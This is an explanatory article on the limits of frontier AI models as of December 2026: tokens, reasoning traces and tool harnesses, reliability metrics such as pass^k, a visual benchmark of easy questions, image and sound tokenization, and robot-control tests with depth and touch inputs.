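# What general-purpose AI models lack: bodies, senses, reliable exact reasoning and mastery over top experts

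## What these models are and what they were said to lack

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing software and describing pictures. Older AI programs usually did only one. The best-known general-purpose models are the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers call the most capable models at any given time "frontier models".

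Descriptions of frontier models in the mid-2020s commonly said that they had no body, took in only text and images, made mistakes in long chains of exact steps, and did not surpass the best human experts in their own fields. Whether each claim was true, and whether it still is, depends on how a model receives a request and produces an answer.

### From a photograph to a total

Suppose someone photographs a ledger page showing 4,817, 2,956, 3,608 and 1,274, and asks a model for the total. (It is 12,655.)

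Software first cuts the request into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which can be short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation or pieces of an image. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, and the same word may divide differently depending on whether it is capitalized or follows a space. Each token has a number in a fixed list, but as Anthropic's *tokens and embeddings* points out, adjacent numbers such as 9906 and 9907 don't indicate related meanings. The model therefore assigns every token a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, where tokens with similar meanings lie close together. A separate process, covered in the discussion of what models see, converts the photograph into image tokens.

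The model itself is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. From all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the end, and the network runs again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred such rounds, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the single steps:

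P(reply) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × P(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model outputs only token numbers and has no other way of acting on anything, which matters a good deal to the question of whether it has a body.

Developers set the weights by training the network. In the first stage, it predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a survey by 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of predicting the 501st word of a Wikipedia article from the first 500. Later stages reward the network for replies that people prefer. The survey's successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explains that they also reward correct answers, mainly in mathematics and code.

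The weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything else the model needs for the ledger has to be in its context window, which holds the request, the photograph and the reply so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification, for a 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 128,000 can be output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* overview, from September 2026, lists a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words. A million tokens held about 750,000 words in the company's older models, which split text into larger pieces, so token counts from different models are not directly comparable. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, which it calls context rot. When a conversation nears the window's limit, software can replace the earlier parts with a summary, but the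 summary may omit a detail that matters later.

If the model answers the ledger question at once, it must write the leading "12" of 12,655 first, although the 2 depends on a carry from columns it has not yet worked out. A reasoning trace avoids this problem. It is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, in this case adding the columns one by one, starting with "7 + 6 + 8 + 4 = 25, write 5, carry 2". Each line stays in the context window, so the next line can build on it. Companies call this "thinking", but the software developer Armin Ronacher notes that the traces are ordinary text, which the model writes to a scratchpad and a parser separates from the visible answer. Traces can improve results substantially. In 2024 OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write long traces, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for the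 company's GPT-4o, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Writing a trace takes time and money. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide explains that reasoning tokens take up room in the context window and that the company bills for them, even though customers cannot see them. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, a photograph of 2,000 tokens costs two cents to read, and a trace of 1,000 tokens costs five cents to write.

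The model can also add the column by writing a one-line program, 4817 + 2956 + 3608 + 1274, and leaving the sum to a computer. This takes a harness, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The safety reports call it scaffolding. The harness recognizes the program in the model's output, runs it, and places the result in the context window as new tokens. The addition is now exact, but the total may still be wrong. If the model misread the 7 in 4,817 as a 1, the program would return 12,649 instead of 12,655.

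A harness also lets a model that outputs only text act through tools. OpenAI's specification for GPT-6 Astra lists text as the model's only output but includes image generation and computer use among its tools. The model writes a request, and other software draws the picture or moves the mouse. A robot arm can serve as a tool in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The claim that AI cannot do arithmetic may therefore be true of a model working alone but false of the system people use.

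### Where the list of limits came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a model whose input was limited to images and text and whose output was text. Its performance was uneven. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell below the 5th percentile. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, it earned 30 points out of 150 with image input and 36 without. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 invented facts, made reasoning errors, had a limited context window, did not learn from experience, and could be confidently wrong without double-checking its work. This list did not mention the lack of a body. A later history, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credits the report with setting a precedent for publishing a model's limitations alongside its scores, which influenced the wider industry.

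Outside critics described the weakness in exact reasoning more sharply. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) argued that GPT-4 could not reliably add or multiply, and that it was naive to expect a general language model to plan. Its evidence is a set of transcribed exchanges, which show that the errors happened but not how often, and the paper cautions that the same prompt might give a different result on another run. It also argues that even simplified versions of the planning problem are PSPACE-complete, meaning that no one knows a fast method that solves every case. That argument seems to apply equally to people, who have no such method either but can still plan a week's work because everyday cases are rarely the hardest ones.

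*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) tried to make the complaint precise by separating how a model runs from how it learns. When a model runs, every later token builds on the earlier ones, so errors can compound. Defenders of the method appeal to the chain rule of probability, the product shown above, which guarantees that every distribution of texts, including texts by careful planners, has a next-token predictor that fits it. The paper replies that training may not find this predictor. Both sides were writing before o1 and its successors, whose traces let a model correct a written mistake before giving its answer.

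The interim report of May 2024 added the body to the list of things general-purpose models lacked. It said the models could not effectively control physical robots or machines, although researchers had used ChatGPT to run 25 simulated inhabitants of a virtual town. It also said that models were skilled at formal reasoning but had difficulty combining many steps. It cited a theoretical limit of the standard network design, but said the limit's practical relevance was unclear. Each edition in the series also listed tasks that, in the writers' judgement, most experts agreed AI could not perform.

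| Task | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful robot work, such as housework | listed | listed | listed |
| Reliably avoiding false statements | listed | listed | listed |
| Independent projects lasting several days | – | listed | listed |
| New ideas or insight | listed | – | listed |
| Equal performance in languages with little digital text | – | – | listed |

All three editions list housework and false statements among the models' weaknesses. The first also lists trouble coming up with new ideas. The 2025 edition omits this, and the 2026 edition brings it back as difficulty with mathematics and science problems that need "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". Models are unlikely to have gained originality and then lost it, so the lists probably reflect the writers' choice of examples as well as the state of the technology.

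The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a narrower question, what still kept AI from automating most mental work, so its list of limitations leaves out the lack of a body. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, its summary of the answers, includes unreliability, a lack of original insight, and weak performance on work that is hard to check. The last weakness comes from training, because developers can easily reward right answers when a program can verify them, but few strategic decisions can be checked this way. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect further scaling of language models to be enough, so its list may understate problems that other researchers consider fundamental.

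These lists went out of date quickly. The February 2026 report said the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. By July, *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a survey on an internet forum, put the equivalent figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos at around 17 hours, based on charts by the evaluation group METR. A reader commented on the survey that it would be silly to fault a model for not proving, for example, the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem open since 1859, but a proof made with AI followed in November.

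### Four meanings of "lacks"

Much of the confusion in these lists comes from the word "lacks," which can mean four different things, each calling for a different remedy.

A model may lack a channel for some kind of input. GPT-6 Astra does not accept sound, so it cannot hear a recording, however skilled it is. Such a gap can be confirmed from the model's specification. A harness can often work around it, for instance by passing along a transcript, but the model then misses whatever the transcript leaves out, such as a speaker's tone of voice.

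A model may lack an ability altogether, failing however often it is asked even though it receives the input and can express an answer. This is the hardest claim to establish, because researchers observe behavior under particular prompts, as the interim report stressed, and have to infer the ability behind it. The 2026 report describes how models abruptly improved at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. An experimenter who had tried only direct questions could have wrongly concluded that the models lacked this ability.

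A model may also have an ability but use it unreliably. In the forum survey's figures, Claude Mythos succeeds on 99% of four-minute tasks, 80% of tasks that take around three hours, and 50% of those that take around 17 hours, so the length of task it can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. The 17-hour figure may be useful to someone who can check every result and retry, but the four-minute figure is more relevant to unattended work where a single failure would be a serious problem.

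Finally, a model may be able to do a task but be too expensive or too slow to use for it. An hour of high-definition video at 60 frames per second contains 216,000 frames, and the forum survey estimates 2,000 tokens for each, or 432 million in all. At the $8 per million input tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, reading them would cost about $3,460. Sending one frame per second would reduce the cost to about $58, but the video would still take 7.2 million tokens, more than seven times what a million-token window holds, and the model would miss anything that happens between frames. For some tasks, such as catching a falling cup, delay can matter more than cost.

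As of December 2026, a frontier language model has no body because it has no channel to one. When a harness connects it to a robot, it can control the robot, but slowly and unreliably. The leading text-and-image models have no channel for sound or touch, though some other models do take in sound. They have a channel for sight but interpret images unreliably. Models can do long exact calculations, but not reliably without tools. The old claim that they cannot surpass the best experts no longer holds across problems whose answers can be checked, where AI has proved famous open conjectures. In work that rests on judgement, models have the ability but are unreliable.

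## How a gap between a model and a person is measured

Sampling is partly random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The way testers count its attempts therefore affects whether it appears to have an ability. Whether it appears to fall short of people also depends on which people they test and under what rules.

### Counting attempts

The usual score is accuracy on one attempt, also written pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k of them do. If a model gets a question right with probability p, and its attempts are independent of each other, then:

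pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A model that is right 97% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts, but it will succeed on all four only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and on all sixteen of sixteen attempts about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The same multiplication limits a model's horizon length, the number of dependent steps it can complete without error at a chosen success rate.

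Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, suits work where something other than the model can pick out the successful attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, 164 Python problems with automatic tests for a correct program. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. More attempts don't help a customer-service agent that has already cancelled the wrong flight. For such work, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of their simulated shop tasks on a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on only about 25%.

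Testers don't know p, so they run each question n times, count the c correct answers, and average these estimates over all questions:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers out of six, pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

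The 89% and 61% above also assume that errors are spread evenly across questions. Suppose instead that a model always answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and always fails the other three. Its accuracy, pass^4, pass^16 and pass@4 are then all 97%. Clustered errors thus raise pass^k and lower pass@k. GPT-4o's accuracy on the shop tasks was 61%, and it succeeded eight times in a row on 25% of them. With evenly spread errors, it would have done so on only 2%. Retrying helps little with clustered errors, but a user who knows where they cluster can avoid those questions.

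### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy. The Google DeepMind test has 544 prompts, 316 of them with an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, each made up of a seed prompt and three variants that change names, word order or layout but call for the same skill. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times without tools.

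The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four prompts in a family four times. The researchers calculate pass^4 for each prompt, multiply the four results together, and average over the families. One wrong answer can lower the score sharply. For example, a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right scores 33% for that family.

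| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9th) | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (18th) | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

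The top five models reached 96% to 98% on one attempt but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Evenly spread errors would have lowered that average to about 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are nearly equal, which shows that its errors were almost completely clustered. It failed about eleven prompts nearly every time and rarely failed the others. Its family pass^4 was 92.4% because those eleven prompts were scattered over about ten families.

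Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they got at least one answer right in nearly every family of prompts. This seems a little generous, since one success in sixteen is enough and may come on a different prompt from the one the model keeps failing. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed all six times. But failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three prompts combined. Something in that prompt evidently caused the failures, and neither chance nor a missing skill explains them well.

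About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model classified the errors, and a second model put the share at 72%. The share depends on the mix of prompts, over half of which have images, and on the two weakest models, which produced about a third of the wrong answers. Comparing scores gives firmer evidence. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on family pass^4 for text-only prompts and 64% to 89% for prompts with images.

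The researchers' choice of prompts also affects the scores. They kept a seed prompt only if a failure would look absurd to an onlooker and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Every variant also had to make at least one model from a panel of seven fail. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, where errors are presumably rarer. The selection affects the tested models less directly, because 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished writing the prompts, though these newer models may share the weaknesses of earlier ones.

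Four people attempted each seed, and the researchers kept it only if at least three succeeded. Average human accuracy was 80.3% on the 315 candidate seeds and 90.8% on the 136 that survived this filter and a later audit. The exam thus favors questions that people pass and models fail, yet the best models still beat the average person on a single attempt. The exam measures how far models are from perfect consistency, but whether people are more consistent than models is unknown because the human testers saw each seed once and never saw the variants. If their errors were evenly spread, people with 90.8% accuracy would succeed sixteen times in a row only 21% of the time.

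### Choices that widen or narrow the gap

The same human answers could have produced a very different baseline. At least three of the four people solved each surviving seed, so their majority answer would score 100%, ahead of every model, whereas the average individual trails the leading models. A perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam would require the combined knowledge of many specialists, which no single professional has. The test has 2,500 expert-level questions on subjects such as ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and the anatomy of birds. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 researchers created it and removed any question that an AI answered correctly during testing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts many tests on one chart by expressing each score as a percentage of its human baseline. This makes trends easy to see, but 100% almost certainly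 represents different people on a test of everyday image recognition than on one of PhD-level science.

The budget for each attempt can reverse a conclusion about which tasks a model is worse at. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on the mathematical and algorithmic families of Humanity's First Exam and 66.8% on the vision families, so it looked worse at exact procedures than at seeing. At high effort, it scored 97.5% and 69.9%. A step budget, which caps the number of actions or model calls in one attempt, can matter just as much for agents and robots.

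Prompting effort also affects scores. Some models, for example, suddenly improved at adding large numbers when people told them to work step by step. For customer-service agents, *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) went further, using a system of several cooperating agents to make τ-bench results more dependable. A score from such a system reflects the engineering as well as the model. Stanford HAI warns that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable, and that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own.

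Rules about tools affect people's scores too. Kelly and colleagues barred their human testers from using calculators, character counters and copy-and-paste, to match the conditions for the models. Three of four people then missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. A person with a text editor or a model that can run a short program could avoid that mistake. The ban makes sense for measuring unaided ability, but an employer comparing a clerk and a model that both have computers would learn little from the results.

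Leaked questions can make a model look better than it is, because it may have seen the answers in training. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2025 critics said Meta had used specially tuned versions of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard and might have trained it on test data, which Meta disputed. To guard against leaks, Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private. Google DeepMind has begun trying a more elaborate safeguard, testing proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

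Even a test that stays secret can become too easy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) say in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they wrote Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, which left little room to tell them apart. Leading models then gained 30 percentage points on the new exam in one year. Faulty questions also start to matter when scores approach the maximum. Kelly and colleagues' audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human check, over problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. Stanford HAI gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that this is the share of bad questions among fifty that a program had flagged, not among all the questions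 in the set.

A gap in scores may also be a poor measure of the gap in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Lewis makes the same criticism of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter most, while in scientific discovery a low success rate could already be valuable.

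### Scoring all abilities at once

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the separate tests into one profile. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. The profile follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total.

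| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

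Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. The closest skill to a physical one in the profile is moving a mouse pointer quickly. A model without a body could therefore score 100%, and none of GPT-5's missing 43 points are due to lacking one. Vision and hearing together count for 20 points. The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient educated adult, so surpassing the best experts earns no extra points.

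They also don't accept tools as a substitute for an ability. In their view, a web search hides a model's unreliable recall, and a long context window hides its inability to store new memories. This is reasonable for a profile of the model alone, but it may understate what a complete system can do for its user. GPT-4's zero for vision presumably refers to a text-only version, since OpenAI's technical report describes a GPT-4 that accepted images.

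The equal weights have drawn the most direct criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get nine points for its speed, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the total under a range of averaging rules, some of which penalize weak abilities more heavily. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a simple sum can hide a severe weakness, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

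Another objection is that the definition leaves out acting on one's own initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves unclear whether success under prompting is enough, so two testers could disagree about a model that solves a problem only after careful instructions.

Tests made for people may not measure the same things in a machine. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls using them this way "fundamentally misleading". In people, a single intelligence score is informative because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Lewis notes that models' scores on different benchmarks also rise and fall together, which gives some support to using a combined score. But GPT-5's total of 57% includes full marks in mathematics and none for forming new memories. Hardly any educated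 adult has such a profile, so what that total would predict about a person is a poor guide to what GPT-5 can do.

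## What a model can see and hear, and what it gets wrong

Most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam were visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. Some visual errors begin before the network runs, when software converts the picture into tokens and discards part of it.

### How an image becomes tokens

An image file is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. Software divides this grid into square patches. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so each patch holds 3,072 numbers. Claude uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide.

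The network then converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in the same kind of space as the word tokens. Neither company publishes the details of its network, but the usual design in the research literature begins like this:

v = W·x + p

Here x is the list of pixel values in one patch, W is a table of weights, and p is a vector that represents the patch's position in the picture. Further layers, together called a vision encoder, compare the patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can reflect that the fur is part of a dog's ear. The resulting vectors enter the context window next to the text tokens, and the model then processes both in the same way.

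A word token comes from a fixed list, so the model can write it out again exactly. An image token of this kind is a vector that the encoder computes, so a model that produces only text can describe it in words but can't copy it into its reasoning trace.

The number of patches determines the price. For Claude, an image costs:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, because a patch that only partly overlaps the picture still counts. For Claude Fable 5.2, a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels needs 72 × 54 patches, or 3,888 tokens, which cost about three cents at list price. GPT-6 Astra needs 63 × 47 = 2,961 patches for the same photograph. OpenAI multiplies that by 1.2 for billing, so the photograph counts as 3,554 tokens and costs about three and a half cents.

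Anthropic shrinks large photographs before Claude processes them, while GPT-6 Astra keeps every pixel by default. Recent Claude models take at most 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, and anything bigger is reduced to the largest size that meets both limits. A typical phone picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels ends up at about 2,212 by 1,659, with less than a third of its original pixels. If it shows a ledger page, a digit 20 pixels tall shrinks to 11, and a handwritten 7 becomes easier to mistake for a 1. At full size in GPT-6 Astra, the same picture uses 14,100 tokens, which cost 14 cents.

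GPT-6 Astra also has a size limit, as the software rejects any image of more than 30,000 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000-by-6,000-pixel image, which needs 35,344 patches. A user can still send that image at a lower level of detail, which reduces it to 2,500 patches and keeps about 7% of the pixels.

Cropping an image is often better than shrinking it. Someone who needs only the figures in one corner of the ledger can crop the image to a piece of 1,000 by 750 pixels, which Claude will read at full resolution using 972 tokens. Developers who use Gemma 4, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, can set a budget of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image. Google's *Vision understanding* guide recommends high budgets for small details and low ones for processing video frames quickly.

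### Sound and video

A digital sound recording is a long series of air pressure measurements, often 16,000 or more per second. A common way to prepare it for a network is to cut it into short overlapping slices and calculate how much energy each slice has at different pitches. The result, a spectrogram, is in effect a picture of the sound with time along one side and pitch along the other. An encoder then turns it into vectors, much as it would an image. Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, computes a new slice every hundredth of a second, and its encoder condenses these into 50 vectors per second.

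Two kinds of system handle sound differently but look the same to a user. Some models process sound directly, and the vectors representing it join the other tokens in the context window. Other systems first use a speech recognizer to turn the recording into text, and the language model receives only that text.

Transcribing speech takes far fewer tokens than processing the sound directly. At 150 words a minute, a minute of speech is about 200 text tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model that processed sound directly, used 32 tokens per second, or 1,920 for the same minute. Some of the extra tokens are wasted, but others carry the speaker's tone, the pauses, a second voice in the background and every sound that isn't speech. A transcript of a knocking engine, for example, is no use to a mechanic. Transcription errors are also harder to repair, because a language model that receives "fifteen"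 for "fifty" has no recording to check. Humming a tune and asking what it was is a rough test of whether a system processes sound directly or only reads a transcript.

Most systems handle video as a series of still images, so the sampling rate limits what they can notice. Gemini 2.5 took one frame per second by default. At that rate, an event lasting d seconds, where d is less than one, has a probability of d of appearing in a frame. A cup that falls off a table 75 centimeters high is in the air for about 0.39 seconds, so the chance that a frame shows it falling is about 39%. Two frames can never both show it in the air, so the model can't measure its speed. The model may see only a cup on the table and then pieces on the floor, and infer that the cup fell.

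Repeated movements can mislead a model that sees one frame of video per second. Car turn signals flash between one and two times a second. If one flashes exactly once or twice a second, every frame catches it at the same point in its cycle, so it looks permanently on or permanently off. A wheel that turns once a second appears to stand still. Reading the individual frames more skillfully wouldn't fix this, because they don't contain the missing information.

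A model that takes only images can still receive video if a harness extracts the frames. If someone uploads an animation to Claude directly, Anthropic uses only the first frame, so Claude receives an animation of a traffic light changing from red to green as a picture of a red light. If a harness instead sends one high-definition frame per second, at 2,691 tokens each, Claude's context window fills up after about six minutes. Halving the width and height reduces each frame to 700 tokens, but a request can include only 600 images, which is ten minutes of video at that rate.

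### Which inputs the leading models accept

In December 2026, two of the leading models still took in only text and images. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as the inputs of all current Claude models and text as their output. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the same inputs and output for Anthropic's top model. GPT-6.2 Astra also takes text and images and answers in text, with no support for sound or video, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a summary of the launch from the software directory TrustList. That matches OpenAI's own specification for GPT-6 Astra.

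The description never fitted every model. Google has built its Gemini models to take in text, images, sound and video since the first generation in 2023, and Gemini 4 very probably does the same.

Even at OpenAI, whether a model can hear depends on which one the customer picks. The company sells a separate model, gpt-audio, which takes in sound and replies in sound or text but, according to OpenAI's specification, accepts no images. Its context window is 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's, and its knowledge ends in October 2023, two and a half years before GPT-6 Astra's does. A developer who wants one assistant to watch and listen with these two models would have to connect them through text, and would again lose what transcription leaves out. The lack of audio input therefore limits users of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is weak evidence about what this kind of network could do.

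### Touch, depth and other senses without a channel

None of these models has a standard input for touch, force, smell or the position of a body. But instruments can measure all of them to some degree, and a harness can pass on the readings as numbers in the text or as a picture. Body position is the easiest, because a robot arm already measures its joint angles and gripper location, and a few numbers describe them completely. Smell is much harder. An electronic nose produces a pattern of chemical sensor readings, and few texts connect such patterns to particular smells, so a model has probably had little chance to learn what the numbers mean.

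Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested depth and touch with GPT-6 Astra in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. The model controlled a simulated robot arm and received camera images and the arm's position after every movement. The researchers added further information in different forms and counted how often the model completed its tasks. The depth test used four tasks with ten attempts each, and the touch test used five tasks with twenty attempts each.

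| Test | What the model received | Success | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Camera images | 47.5% | 1.05 million |
| Depth | Images and camera data | 60.0% | 0.99 million |
| Depth | Images, camera data and an instruction to estimate depth first | 62.5% | 1.12 million |
| Depth | Images and a depth map | 67.5% | 1.10 million |
| Depth | Images and a tool that locates a chosen point in space | 60.0% | 1.38 million |
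| Touch | Camera images | 14% | 0.42 million |
| Touch | Touch readings without camera images | 16% | 0.57 million |
| Touch | Images and touch readings as pictures | 30% | 0.65 million |
| Touch | Images and forces as text | 50% | 0.45 million |
| Touch | Images, with touch as both pictures and text | 48% | 0.55 million |

Depth is a problem because a single photograph doesn't fix it. A small cup close to the camera and a large one further away can produce the same image. If the distance Z is known, simple geometry gives the sideways position X of an object:

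X = (u − c) × Z / f

In this formula, u is the object's horizontal position in the image, c is the center of the image, and f is the focal length, all in pixels. For example, with a focal length of 600 pixels, a drawer handle 120 pixels to the right of center is 10 centimeters to the right if it is 50 centimeters away, and 12 centimeters if it is 60 centimeters away. The "camera data" in the table includes f, c, and the camera's position and orientation, but not Z, which the model has to judge from the picture.

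GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at judging depth. In three examples that Zhou and colleagues checked against the simulator, its estimates were off by an average of 1.9, 3.8 and 3.4 centimeters. That is probably accurate enough to move toward a bowl but not to grip a thin handle. In one attempt to open a drawer using only camera images, the model moved the arm too far, hit the corner of the cabinet and twisted the wrist out of line. When it also had a depth map, an image that records each point's distance from the camera, it stopped at the right place and gripped the handle.

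The model succeeded more often with the depth map than with the tool, although both were perfectly accurate. This is probably because a map shows all the surrounding surfaces at once, whereas the tool gives the position of one point at a time, and the model has to know which points to ask about. These differences are small, though. The model succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts with camera images alone and 27 of 40 with the depth map, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce. The maps also came from the simulator, and a real depth camera has noise and gaps, especially on shiny or transparent objects.

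The results for touch are more reliable because each condition had 100 attempts. The model succeeded about one time in seven with either vision or touch alone, and much more often with both. Describing the forces in text worked better than showing the sensor's readings as a picture. While inserting an HDMI plug, for example, the model treated a rise in vertical force as a sign that the plug was blocked. It corrected the plug's position and resumed pushing once the force had fallen.

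The comparison between text and pictures somewhat favors text. The text gave the model forces already calculated along three axes, while the pictures showed the raw response of many small sensors, which the model had to interpret first. Zhou and colleagues lean towards concluding that models understand numbers better than pictures, but part of the improvement may come from software having done that work. Still, adding the pictures to the text brought no further gain, so the model apparently got little useful information from them.

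Supplying touch this way also has a limit similar to that of sampled video, because the model received new readings only after each movement. In the best condition, it made about nine movements per attempt. A person holding a slippery bottle feels it start to slide and tightens their grip within a fraction of a second, but GPT-6 Astra could detect the slip only after the movement ended. Half the attempts failed even with the best form of touch, so a reading the model can interpret may still arrive too late or call for a movement it can't carry out well.

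### Clocks, rooms and small differences

AI companies warn that their models can make mistakes with ordinary pictures. OpenAI lists problems with small text, rotated images, graphs that distinguish solid from dashed lines, and exact positions, such as those of chess pieces. Anthropic says Claude can make mistakes with images under 200 pixels and that the coordinates it gives are approximate. Both companies say object counts may be approximate too.

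Reading analogue clocks combines several of these difficulties. On ClockBench, which tests models on a variety of clock faces, the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. The same report notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The clock score dates from early 2026 at the latest, and models released since then have improved at many visual tasks, so the gap may well be smaller now.

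Reading a clock takes more precision than people realize. At m minutes past hour h, the minute hand points 6m degrees from the top, and the hour hand 30h + m/2 degrees. On a clock 200 pixels wide, with a minute hand 80 pixels long, one minute moves the tip by about 8 pixels, a quarter of the width of one of GPT-6 Astra's patches. A vector that records only which patch contains the tip is therefore too imprecise to give the minute.

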